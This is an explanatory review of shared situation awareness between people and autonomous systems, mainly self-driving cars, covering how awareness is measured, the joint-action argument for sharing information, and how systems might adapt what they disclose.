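# Shared situation awareness between people and autonomous systems, and why the systems may need to adapt what they communicate

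## What shared situation awareness is and how it is measured

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means for their task and what is likely to happen next. When two parties work together, their shared situation awareness is the degree to which they have the same awareness of the parts of the situation that both need to know about. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, developed these ideas largely in aviation and military command. They now apply them to people who work alongside systems that sense, decide and act for themselves, such as self-driving cars.

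Suppose a car is driving itself down a city street. It slows because its sensors have detected a cyclist on the right who is approaching a parked van and will have to swing out around it. The person in the driver's seat has been watching the traffic on the left and hasn't noticed the cyclist, so the road looks empty to them. The car is driving correctly, but the person has to guess whether it is braking for a reason or has a fault. If they guess that it has a fault, they may well press the accelerator.

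### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers start from a definition of situation awareness that Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, gave in 1988. It has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, builds its chapter on the subject around this definition.

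On the city street, Level 1 is noticing the cyclist and the van. Level 2 is understanding that the van blocks the cyclist and that the only way around it is across the car's path. Level 3 is expecting the cyclist to pull out in the next second or two. A driver may see the cyclist but not connect the cyclist with the van, and so reach Level 1 without the others. An error at a lower level tends to cause errors at higher levels, since nobody can project the path of a cyclist they haven't noticed. Projection also directs perception, because a driver who expects cyclists on this street will look for them.

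The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. We can't tell from this count how often researchers looked for the link and failed to find it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. A moderate link seems about right, because drivers can notice a cyclist and still brake badly, or miss the cyclist and avoid a crash by luck.

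*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of fourteen earlier reviews, discusses criticisms of the concept at some length. Sarter and Woods regarded "situation awareness" as a label for a variety of mental processes and doubted that it named any one thing. Others object that the three levels impose a hierarchy on what is really a loop, in which expectations guide where a person looks and what the person sees then revises the expectations. Both criticisms matter for measurement, because a test given at a single moment captures what a person knows then but not how they came to know it.

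### Team, shared and distributed awareness

Three terms for the awareness of more than one party are easy to confuse. In a two-person crew flying a remotely piloted aircraft, the pilot needs to know the altitude and fuel state, the sensor operator needs to know the camera settings, and both need to know where the target is.

**Team situation awareness** is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. If the sensor operator knows that fuel is low but the pilot does not, the team's awareness is poor. **Shared situation awareness** is the degree to which the members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know, which in this example is only the target's position. Agreement about the camera settings would not add to it, because the pilot does not need to know them.

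Complete and correct team awareness guarantees shared awareness, but the reverse is not true. If the pilot and operator each have a complete and correct picture of everything their own jobs require, they must agree about the target's position, because both jobs require knowing it. But they can agree about the target and still have poor team awareness. The pilot may have lost track of the fuel, or both may believe the target is in the same wrong place.

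**Distributed situation awareness** treats awareness as a property of the whole system, including its instruments and software. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, trace the idea to Stanton and others in 2006. The parts of the system may hold different pictures of the situation as long as those pictures are compatible, and they pass each other only what the receiver can use. A car may track a cyclist's position and speed many times a second while the person in the car knows only that there is a bike on the right, and a distributed account can still treat the system's awareness as complete. Researchers disagree about whether a team needs the same picture or only compatible ones. The difference matters for measurement because an experimenter can test shared awareness by comparing two people's answers, but cannot measure a system's awareness from any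 individual's answers alone.

### When one member of the team is a machine

Human-autonomy teaming means people and autonomous systems working interdependently towards a common goal. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) set out what such a team requires. The machine must have enough agency to act on its own. It must also be able to communicate, and its messages must let the person understand what it intends to do. Person and machine need a common model of the task and of who does what, and each must depend on the other's work. An airliner's autopilot does not meet these requirements. The pilot sets a heading much as a passenger in a lift chooses a floor, and can easily check that the autopilot has complied. By contrast, a pilot could not check every move of a drone flying as a wingman in combat, and would have to rely on it to help when needed. Lyons and colleagues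 concede that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the line between automation and autonomy depends partly on how the person working with them sees them.

How much a person and a car depend on each other varies with the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. These levels are unrelated to Endsley's. Three of them matter here because each gives the person inside a different job.

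- **Level 2, the supervising driver.** The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The person must watch for the rest and step in immediately when necessary. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the US road-safety regulator's plain-language chart, puts it as "You drive, you monitor."
- **Level 3, the driver on call.** The system does all the driving in the conditions for which its makers designed it, and the person need not supervise. The person must still be ready to take over when the system asks, and must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, that may trigger no request at all.
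- **Level 4, the passenger.** Within its design conditions the system does all the driving and also deals with its own failures, if need be by bringing the car to a safe stop. The person may be asleep.

The design assigns these roles, so a driver who ignores the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver under the standard. The role also depends on which feature is running, so a person may be a passenger on the motorway and a driver again at the exit.

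What the person and the car "both need to know" therefore depends on the person's role, even on the same street. A supervising driver needs to know about the cyclist, and failing to see the cyclist is a lapse in the driver's job. A driver on call does not need to follow every cyclist, but needs to be able to build a picture of the road quickly if the car hands back control. A passenger has no driving duty that requires knowing about the cyclist, though they might like to know why the car has just braked. The same questions therefore measure something different for each role, which is a problem for an experimenter who compares the three scores.

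According to the National Academies, each party, human or machine, has to keep track of the task environment, its teammate and itself, as well as the outside world. The task environment consists of the current goals and plans, how far the work has got, and who is responsible for what. In older systems a person could learn most of this once, because the division of labour was fixed. When tasks pass back and forth between person and machine, this knowledge needs constant updating, and a driver may be unsure whether they or the car is steering. Each party also needs a model of its teammate. The person has to judge how reliable the system is in the particular situation, and the system may need to estimate the person's state, such as whether they are paying attention. Each also needs a model of itself. A driver who knows they are tired can hand over a task, and a system that tracks its own limits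 can request help in time or attach an accurate confidence level to its output.

Each of these models has to be good, and they also have to be consistent with each other. The committee expects consistency to be hard to achieve because people and machines have different sensors and interpret what they sense through different models. On the city street, the person doesn't know about the cyclist, and the car may not know what the person has seen. Without some estimate of that, the car has no basis for deciding that this slowing needs explaining and that the last one, for a red light in plain view, did not. In 2022 the committee still listed as an open research question whether a system's awareness of its human teammate improves their coordination. The committee's chapter covers models on both sides, although Gao and colleagues criticize its requirements for concerning only the human side. They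 are right, however, that most earlier work had treated the machine as one more thing for the human to be aware of.

Here, a system's "awareness" means only that it has an internal model of the situation that it can use. The car's software records the cyclist's position and speed, treats the van as an obstacle in the cyclist's way, and predicts that the cyclist's path will cross the car's. These functions correspond well enough to perception, comprehension and projection. A footnote in the National Academies' chapter similarly limits "AI self-awareness" to a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, without implying any form of consciousness.

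### Four ways to measure it

*Measuring Situation Awareness* counts 38 tests. Four approaches matter most in work on people and autonomous systems.

The best-supported measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also devised. The experimenter pauses a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays, asks questions about the situation and then resumes the simulation. The answers are later compared with the "ground truth", the actual state of the simulation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions are clear, concern only what the operator needs to know and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. "Is there a cyclist within thirty metres on your right?" is a suitable question, whereas "Do you feel that the road is safe?" is unsuitable because it has no plainly right or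 wrong answer.

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, applied the method to a real team, following 17 trainees through a US military exercise in rescuing missing or captured personnel. The researchers halted each of five scenarios three times. At every halt the trainees answered the same seven questions without conferring, including how many incidents they were aware of, who was coordinating each, and how great the threat was. The coordinator of the exercise supplied the correct answers. The researchers noticed that a score counting only correct answers barely changes when a trainee reports an incident that never happened, even though the trainee has misunderstood the situation. They therefore scaled each person's score by how accurately that person had counted the incidents, so a trainee who reported four incidents when there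 were three kept only 67% of the score. The same scoring problem arises when someone in a car remembers a pedestrian who was never there.

The evidence for SAGAT is better than for its rivals. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley found in a 2021 meta-analysis that SAGAT detected an expected difference between experimental conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended. Endsley also invented the method, which matters when weighing these results, and the reviewers found the evidence on its reliability thin and inconsistent. Researchers disagree about how intrusive SAGAT is. Endsley found no harm to performance in any of the 11 studies that checked, while others worry that a freeze changes the awareness it is meant to measure. Its largest limitation, which nobody disputes, is that it can't be used on public roads because traffic can't be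 frozen.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is far easier. The best-known scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Salmon, in *Situation awareness measurement*, credits to a 1990 publication by Taylor. It is cheap, works as well on a road as in a laboratory, and doesn't interrupt the task because participants fill it in afterwards. But people can't take into account what they are unaware of having missed. The person in the car on the city street may honestly answer that they understood the situation "very well" because they don't know about the cyclist they missed. Most of the studies that gave people both SART and a test with right and wrong answers found no significant correlation between the two. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings follow people's confidence and their workload, the mental demand of the task. The outcome also affects the ratings, so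 people who did well remember having understood the situation well. Confidence is still worth measuring, since a driver who is confident and wrong has little reason to look again. But higher self-rated awareness shows only that people felt better informed, and finding out whether they were requires a separate test.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while they continue the task with the displays visible. The experimenter records both accuracy and response time, since a fast answer suggests that the person already knew it or knew where to look. This suits real-time work better than freezing the task, but the questions can change what people are aware of. A driver asked "What is on your right?" may look right and learn the answer only then. People can also put off a question until a quieter moment, so the method tends to sample awareness when it is easiest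 to maintain. In Endsley's analysis, SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of cases, and in six of the 15 studies that used it, the questions hurt performance or raised workload.

Eye tracking doesn't require asking people questions. Cameras continuously record where a person looks, for how long and how often, which appeals to designers who want a car to estimate its driver's awareness during the drive. But a glance is evidence of Level 1 awareness (perception) at most. People can look straight at a cyclist and fail to notice them, and a fixation doesn't show whether the viewer has understood what they saw. Of ten studies that compared eye measures with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation. Changing light also makes the recordings less reliable outside the laboratory, and heavy workload itself changes eye movements.

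### Agreement and accuracy

All of these methods score one party at a time, so measuring shared awareness also requires comparing two parties. How the experimenter compares them can change the result substantially.

Suppose an experimenter freezes a simulated drive and asks ten questions about things the driver and the car both need to know. The driver answers on a tablet, and the experimenter reads the car's answers from its internal model as it stood at the moment of the freeze. The results are as follows.

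| Outcome | Questions | Do they agree? | Is the awareness shared and accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1 | Yes | No |
| Only the driver right | 2 | No | No |
| Only the car right | 1 | No | No |

The driver is right on eight questions and the car on seven. They give the same answer to seven, so agreement is 70%. They are both right on six, so accurate shared awareness is 60%. The two percentages differ because the driver and the car make the same mistake on one question.

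Jones and Endsley, who in 2002 listed the possible outcomes for a pair, called that case inaccurate but shared. (Their list has one more outcome, in which both are wrong in different ways; it happens not to occur in this example.) Saner and colleagues take a stricter line and hold that awareness is not truly shared unless it is also correct. To put a number on it they score each person on each question, call the scores p₁ and p₂, and compute

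similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

with the result set to zero when both scores are zero. They then average over the questions. If every answer is simply right (1) or wrong (0), the formula gives 1 when both are right and 0 in every other case, so the driver and the car come out at exactly 60%.

The formula works less well when a question has several parts and the scores are fractions, as they were in the rescue exercise. If there are four incidents, and one trainee describes only the first two correctly while the other describes only the last two correctly, each scores 0.5 and the similarity is a perfect 1, even though there is no incident that both got right. The correction for miscounted incidents does not help, since both counted four. In the driving example, the formula gives about 93% when applied to the overall totals of 0.8 for the driver and 0.7 for the car. Readers of a "shared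 awareness" figure therefore need to know whether the researchers compared answers or only scores.

Three of the four questions outside the 60% are disagreements, which a message could in principle resolve. The car could point out the cyclist, and the driver could tell the car that a police officer is waving traffic through. The fourth is a shared mistake, which is harder to correct. If the driver and the car both take the parked van to be empty when its door is about to open, neither has a reason to alert the other, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

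## Why acting together may require shared awareness, and how much

If a car detects a cyclist and slows down, and the driver lets it, the driver's failure to notice the cyclist does no harm. So a low score for shared awareness matters only if the person and the system need some of the same information to act well together. The argument that they do comes mostly from psychology, particularly research on how people coordinate with each other.

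### The argument from joint action

Joint action means two or more agents coordinating what they do, in time and space, to reach a common goal, such as carrying a heavy table together or helping a child get dressed. Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, propose that it depends on the partners' abilities to share representations of what they are dealing with, predict each other's actions, and include the predicted effects of both partners' actions in their own plans. Applied to a person and an autonomous system, this gives roughly the following argument.

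1. A person and a system act jointly when the result depends on both, and each has to fit what it does to what the other does.
2. To manage this, each must share some representation of the situation with the other, predict what the other will do, and adjust to the prediction.
3. All of that takes information, and sometimes only the partner has it.
4. Doing one's own task well does not in itself pass the information on.
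5. So a system can do its own task perfectly and the joint action can still fail.

Experiments on pairs of people support the claim that partners need each other's information. In one that Sebanz and colleagues describe, Clark and Krych had one person instruct another in building Lego models. The pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor couldn't see the builder's workspace.

In a study by Knoblich and Jordan, participants had to keep a circle on top of a dot that moved back and forth across a screen. One button sped the circle up and another slowed it down. The dot reversed abruptly at the edges, so the best strategy was to stop the circle short of the edge and wait. Some participants had both buttons, while others worked in pairs with one button each. The pairs improved with practice, but they did as well as individuals only when each button press sounded a tone. Without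 the tone, even partners who were good at pressing their own button had to guess at each other's timing.

The tone contained very little information. It didn't indicate why the partner had pressed the button, and the pairs didn't need to know. The result is good evidence that a partner's timing matters, but it provides no particular support for having a car explain its actions in sentences.

People also take account of what a partner can do. Richardson and colleagues asked pairs to lift wooden planks off a conveyor belt, touching them only at the ends. One person could lift a short plank, but a long one needed two. Pairs with longer arms switched from lifting alone to lifting together at longer plank lengths, so they seem to have judged each plank partly by the pair's reach. Someone in a self-driving car must similarly judge what the car can do, but has much less information than a person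 who can see a partner's arms.

All of these experiments studied people acting with other people, so applying the results to machines requires an extra assumption, which could be wrong in either direction. Sebanz and colleagues report that watching an action activates a corresponding representation in the observer's own action system, and that this effect is stronger for actions the observer is expert at. If people predict each other partly in this way, they probably get less help from watching a machine and need more information from its signals. However, some machine actions are familiar. Drivers have braked for cyclists themselves, so watching an automated car do it may still help them predict what it will do.

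People can also get some of this information without receiving a message. A pedestrian who sees that the light is red for traffic can predict that the cars will stop, because the pedestrian knows what drivers are supposed to do. When a car brakes early and gently, the braking itself gives the driver some warning. *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) includes "ways of simplifying coordination" in its account of the minimum an agent needs for joint action, along with representation, monitoring and prediction. Predictable behaviour may therefore convey some of the information that designers would otherwise put on a display.

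### Common ground and the duties of a partner

Common ground is what the parties to a joint activity know, and know that they both know. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in the chapter *Common ground* (1996), calls it "a sine qua non for everything we do with others". *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two people playing a Mozart duet at a piano. They have to coordinate content by playing the same duet, and process by entering together and matching each other's tempo and loudness.

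Common ground requires more than shared awareness. Suppose a car and its driver have both detected a cyclist. A test that compares their answers would score this as accurate shared awareness. But if the driver can't tell whether the car has detected the cyclist, the driver may brake anyway, or hesitate with a foot over the pedal. A dashboard symbol marking the cyclist would give the driver this missing information about the car, even though the driver would learn nothing new about the road.

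In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's account of conversation to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of school football teams. For an activity to be joint, they required that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends significantly on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel, which doesn't count as joint activity.

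Their best example is a convoy, taken from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he plans to follow Alice, who does know it and lives near him. The convoy can fail even if both of them drive well. If Alice drives as she normally would, she may lose Bob at a traffic light or take a short cut too complicated for him to follow. If a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may see her turning down side streets, conclude that she is lost, and give up. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows his way.

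Klein and colleagues call the agreement that Bob and Alice need a "Basic Compact". It is usually tacit, and it requires each party to be reasonably predictable to the other and directable, which means letting the other's actions change its own. Both also have to look out for losses of common ground and repair them, and a party that means to drop out has to say so. These duties translate quite easily into requirements for a car. For example, a steering assistant that switches itself off on a bend without a clear signal has dropped out without telling Bob. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already reduced the requirements for machines to two. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need to.

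The amount of common ground people need depends on the activity. People chatting accept a nod as a sign of understanding, while people negotiating a contract check each other's understanding much more thoroughly. Common ground also saves effort once it exists. A relay runner who shouts "stick" doesn't have to explain that the baton is coming and that the next runner should reach back for it, because the two have trained together. A driver new to a car has had no such training, so a one-word alert may mean nothing to them on the first trip, even if it works after a hundred hours of driving.

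Some researchers doubt that acting together depends this heavily on shared knowledge. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) argue that in realistically complex work people "share activities and not merely concepts", and they treat common ground as only one of four facets of awareness. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron ran into difficulties when they tried to use Clark's theory to analyse a recording of surgeons operating with an endoscopic camera. Klein and colleagues partly anticipate this doubt, since they describe common ground as a process of testing and repairing mutual understanding, not a state of having the same knowledge.

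### A framework for people in self-driving cars

Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, take the theory of joint action into the car and draw a stronger conclusion from it. In their view a car should communicate, and should also change what it communicates as circumstances change. Four factors determine what it should convey:

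- **The goals of the people and the car.** These may include a safe journey, trust in the car, or learning from it.
- **The car's traits.** These cover its driving ability, how it reaches decisions, and the means it has of communicating.
- **The person's traits and states.** Personality and experience belong here, and so do passing states such as tiredness.
- **The driving context.** This includes the traffic and weather outside and the company and distractions inside.

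Together these determine what Kaufman and colleagues call a "success function". They give no formula for it and compare it to a multi-level checklist. For the goal of a safe journey, one item on the checklist is that the person relies on the car when it is capable and not otherwise. To do that, the person must know when to trust it, which requires information such as whether the car has detected the vehicles around it. This information must have the right content and arrive in a suitable medium at a suitable time. The checklist may change if the rain gets heavier or a new passenger gets in.

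They illustrate the framework with a fictional story. A mother and her 15-year-old son take a robotaxi from the airport to their hotel, through heavy traffic and rain. She has never been in a self-driving car, she is tired, and having her son with her makes her less willing to take risks. He is learning to drive and wants to know how the car handles busy streets. They assume the car can drive safely in these conditions.

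The car tells the mother and son not to worry, because it is trained for this situation and has never crashed. That is enough for the son, but the mother asks for more information. The car then displays all the vehicles it has detected and the paths it predicts for them and itself, which satisfies her. Her son likes the display but wants reasons, so he asks why the car is moving left, and it answers aloud that it is getting ready to turn left at the next light. The spoken explanations make the mother's head hurt, so she presses a button to have them shown as text on the screen. Then a pedestrian steps out, the car brakes hard, and her anxiety returns.

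The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that the display would satisfy real passengers, who might find a screen full of moving boxes more alarming than reassuring. Still, the distinction between the first two messages is sensible. The mother has to take the car's word that it never crashes, but she can check the display against what she sees. As Kaufman and colleagues point out, if there were a car in front that the display didn't show, she would know that the robotaxi had missed it.

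That possibility also exposes a weakness in the story, which assumes the car is competent, so trusting it is always correct. If its sensors were failing in the rain, a message that won the mother's trust would meet one of her criteria but defeat the purpose of the list. The goal ought to be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Kaufman and colleagues make this point when they describe safe transport, but elsewhere they treat trust as something the car should simply achieve.

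In the story, the mother asks for more, the son asks why, and the mother presses the button. Each time, a person requests the change and the car responds. Kaufman and colleagues allow that a car might instead sense discomfort and infer its cause, but that is much harder to build, and nothing in the story is a reason to prefer it to a button. People's differing needs are a reason to have some way of varying the messages, but they don't settle whether the car or the person should decide when to vary them.

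The largest gap in the framework is how much awareness is enough. Awareness has to reach a "necessary threshold" for each goal, and the success function determines what is sufficient, but researchers seldom write these criteria down. Kaufman and colleagues leave open how much awareness each party needs and how much each factor matters. They suspect that the usefulness of information doesn't increase linearly with its amount. Unless researchers state the criteria for a goal before running a trial, the framework can fit almost any result, because they can attribute any failure to a requirement the message didn't meet.

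### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument from joint action starts from the fact that the person and the car depend on each other, so it is stronger when the person has more to do. It is strongest for a driver on call, who may have to resume control from the automated system (a takeover). Just before a takeover, the car has a detailed record of the cyclist's position, but the driver may not know where the cyclist is and will need to know a second later to steer.

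When a driver supervises all the time, the driver and the system are constantly interdependent, but the argument for shared awareness has a limit, because the driver is there largely to catch what the system misses. If the system hasn't detected a cyclist, it can't report the cyclist, and it may have no indication that there is anything to report. The driver needs information about the road that the system doesn't have. The system can then help only indirectly, for example by showing everything it has detected, so that the driver can spot the omission, or by disclosing in advance that it performs badly in low sun.

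When a passenger has no driving duties, the car's safety doesn't depend on whether the passenger understands it, any more than a train's does. For most of the journey, the passenger and the car aren't interdependent. There are exceptions, such as when a passenger is about to open the door and needs to know about a cyclist coming up alongside. But the main reasons to inform a passenger are comfort, trust and learning.

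These can be good reasons, but they need their own support. The son wants the explanation as part of the ride, so it doesn't also have to be justified by safety. Kaufman (2025) observes in the dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* that a car could drive perfectly and people still wouldn't ride in it if they didn't trust it. That is true, but refusing to use a car is different from failing to coordinate with it on the road. Evidence that an explanation makes passengers more willing to ride would support the point about trust, but it wouldn't show whether anyone is safer.

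### Does better awareness go with better performance?

If partners need information in order to act well, people with better situation awareness should perform better. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis counted 47 studies that support this, but the method behind that count matters a good deal. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) examined the method after the meta-analysis had appeared online ahead of print. Endsley gave a study full marks for predictiveness if it reported at least one statistically significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, even if its other correlations did not meet that standard. The average correlations included only those that were significant or nearly so.

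Studies can pass a test like this quite easily. Bakdash and colleagues suppose that the true correlation is 0.29 and that a study has 24 participants, which was the median. One test then has about a 41% chance of giving a significant result. But the median study reported three correlations, and the chance that at least one of three is significant is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

So nearly four studies in five would get full marks, although most individual tests would fail.

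Endsley used the filter because not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. For example, nobody would expect a pilot's knowledge of the fuel state to predict how well the sensor operator aims the camera. But a researcher has to decide which pairings are relevant before seeing the results, and Endsley's method selected them using the results.

When Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed 38 of the papers using all 241 correlations reported in detail, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 21% to about 8%. The true figure may be lower still, because 14 of the papers mentioned a further 139 tests without giving usable numbers, typically because the results weren't significant. In a separate systematic review, Bakdash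 (2021) and five co-authors found an average of 0.26 across 678 correlations from 77 papers. The plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may perform slightly worse.

The link between awareness and performance is probably real but modest on average. The moderate association in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* is consistent with this. There is less evidence about joint action than the totals suggest, because only three of the 38 papers Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed measured awareness and performance at the team level. Nearly all the others are about individuals doing their own jobs.

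A correlation between awareness and performance also doesn't show that awareness improves performance. Experience may separately improve what drivers notice and how well they brake. An easy drive gives people time to look around and also makes good performance likely. Drivers who are already coping have attention to spare for the rest of the road. If these explanations account for much of the correlation, a dashboard message could raise a driver's awareness score without changing the driving. Bakdash and co-authors likewise warn that measures which improve awareness may not bring meaningful gains in performance. An experiment could test this by giving the message to some drivers but not others and measuring both awareness and driving.

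### Must the partners share the same picture?

Even if information must pass between partners, researchers disagree about what the partners should end up with. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications on ships and similar settings, contrasts three positions. Endsley defends shared awareness, while Stanton and Salmon defend distributed awareness, which requires only that partners' pictures of the situation be compatible. Nancy Cooke and colleagues place team cognition in the interaction itself. On their account, teams bring knowledge together as needed by communicating, so there is no need to treat the sum of what members know as the team's knowledge.

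Two collisions that Josten mentions show why the choice matters. In 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad hit a tanker, the Sola TS. Josten supposes that the people on the bridge had settled on the same mistaken picture and looked for information that confirmed it. If so, they already agreed, and a team member with a different view would have helped more than further agreement. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal. Josten attributes the failure to give way to ineffective communication between the destroyer's bridge and its Combat Information Centre. The two groups needed to pass on the right information, but they didn't need identical pictures of the sea around them.

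Endsley's position and the distributed view differ less than the argument between them suggests. Endsley's definition requires agreement only about what both parties need to know, so their pictures can differ in most respects. Supporters of the distributed view have to say when two pictures count as compatible. If they judge compatibility only by whether the team coordinated successfully, their claim that compatible pictures produce good coordination is circular. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two views may be a matter of perspective, and that most goals need some shared and some distributed awareness. In their story, the mother and the car have to share a rough picture of the traffic, but only the car needs the exact distances and only the mother can judge whether she feels safe.

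## How a machine can decide what to say and when

A car's sensors may track dozens of objects on a city street, while the driver needs to hear about only one of them, or none. Which one matters depends on what the driver has already seen and is about to do. Adaptive communication takes account of this by changing whether, when, how or what a system communicates according to the person, the goal and the situation. It works as a loop:

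1. Estimate what the person knows.
2. Compare the estimate with what the joint goal requires the person to know.
3. Choose the content, moment and medium of a message, or choose silence.
4. Check whether the message had the intended effect, and update the estimate.

*Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) gives a simple example from ordinary cars, the blind-spot assistant, which always assumes that the driver can't see a certain area beside the car. A vehicle in that area matters little while the driver stays in lane, but once the driver indicates, it matters enough to justify a more disturbing audible warning. The assistant's designers did the estimating and comparing in advance, for one hazard, whereas a system with many possible messages has to do both while it is running.

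### Weighing a surprise against an interruption

Every message, even an unnecessary one, takes some of the person's attention. A simple rule is for the machine to speak if the chance that the person is unaware, multiplied by the harm of a surprise, exceeds the harm of interrupting. If a surprise rates 10 on some scale of harm and an interruption rates 2, the machine would speak whenever the chance that the person is unaware is above 2/10, or 0.2.

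| What the car's camera indicates | Chance the person is unaware | Expected cost of silence | Cost of speaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| On the phone | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | Speak |
| "Watching", but the reading is wrong one time in five | 0.24 | 2.4 | 2 | Speak |

The 0.24 in the last row is an average over two possibilities. The person really is watching four times in five and is on the phone one time in five, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. The break-even error rate is one in seven. If the camera is wrong more often than that, the car should speak even when the reading is "watching", so it would speak every time and its messages would no longer adapt to the driver.

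We can also use the example to calculate the value of better sensing. When the poor camera gives a "watching" reading, the car's best choice is to speak, with a penalty of 2. If the car could tell the two cases apart, it would stay silent four times out of five, with an expected penalty of 1, and speak the other time, with a penalty of 2, so the average would fall to 1.2.

The rule assumes that the message always gets through. If a spoken warning gets through only four times in five, it prevents 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 of expected cost in the doubtful case. This is less than the 2 it costs to deliver, so silence is again the better choice. The same calculation applies to the choice of medium. Suppose an icon on the windscreen costs only 0.5 but the driver notices it half the time, while a spoken warning always gets through. In the doubtful case, the icon gains 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the spoken warning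 gains 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the icon is better. For the person on the phone, the spoken warning is better because it gains 6 and the icon gains at most 3.5.

These figures for the harm done by a surprise or an interruption are all invented, and a designer would have trouble finding real ones. A surprise might cause a moment's irritation or a collision. The harm from an interruption probably isn't constant either, since people who have heard nine useless warnings may ignore the tenth.

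### What the system can disclose

The rule decides whether to send a given message, but it needs a supply of possible messages. A widely used scheme comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted the information an operator may need about an intelligent system into three levels. They borrowed the structure from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In the case of the cyclist and the parked van, the levels would look like this:

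- **Level 1, current actions and plans.** The car is slowing and means to stay behind the cyclist.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** The van blocks the cyclist's way, and there isn't room for the car to pass at the same time.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes.** The cyclist will probably pull out within two seconds, and the car will lose about five seconds. This level includes how uncertain the system is about its projections.

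Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels do not build on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning between them. They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, since disclosing more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less. They count it as a success when the operator accepts a correct suggestion or overrides a wrong one with a correct adjustment.

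The original scheme covers only what the machine tells the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends it so that the person also conveys goals, reasoning and projections to the machine, and both keep track of who is responsible for which task. For example, a planning system might disclose that it chose a route to satisfy three constraints. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that the third no longer applies and tell the system to drop it. Without the disclosure, the operator might never have realised that the plan was worse than it needed to be. The revised scheme also includes feedback within the machine. If a vehicle meets an obstruction, its projection changes, and the mismatch with its goal causes it to replan. The new plan brings new reasons and projections, so a message that was accurate ten seconds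 ago may need replacing.

Experiments on the scheme suggest that more disclosure helps up to a point, and that the point varies. In one experiment described in the 2018 paper, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. The second group was less likely than the first to accept bad advice uncritically and chose better routes, without reporting a higher workload. Adding the age of the information returned results to about where they had been without a reason. Participants may not have known how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. Reported trust was higher in the two groups that performed worse, which is a good reason not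 to use trust as the measure of success.

When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment but displayed information about both routes, the reasons were less useful. They harmed people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. These results are some of the better evidence for adapting messages, because the effect of the same sentence depended on who read it and what else they could see.

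The value of disclosing uncertainty also differed between tasks. Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants to watch for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing projected outcomes improved participants' understanding and prediction of the robot, but adding uncertainty information did not improve them further. In a study by Stowers and colleagues, participants chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. They performed best when the display included uncertainty, although they took longer to respond. A plausible explanation is that uncertainty matters more to people choosing a plan than to people only monitoring one.

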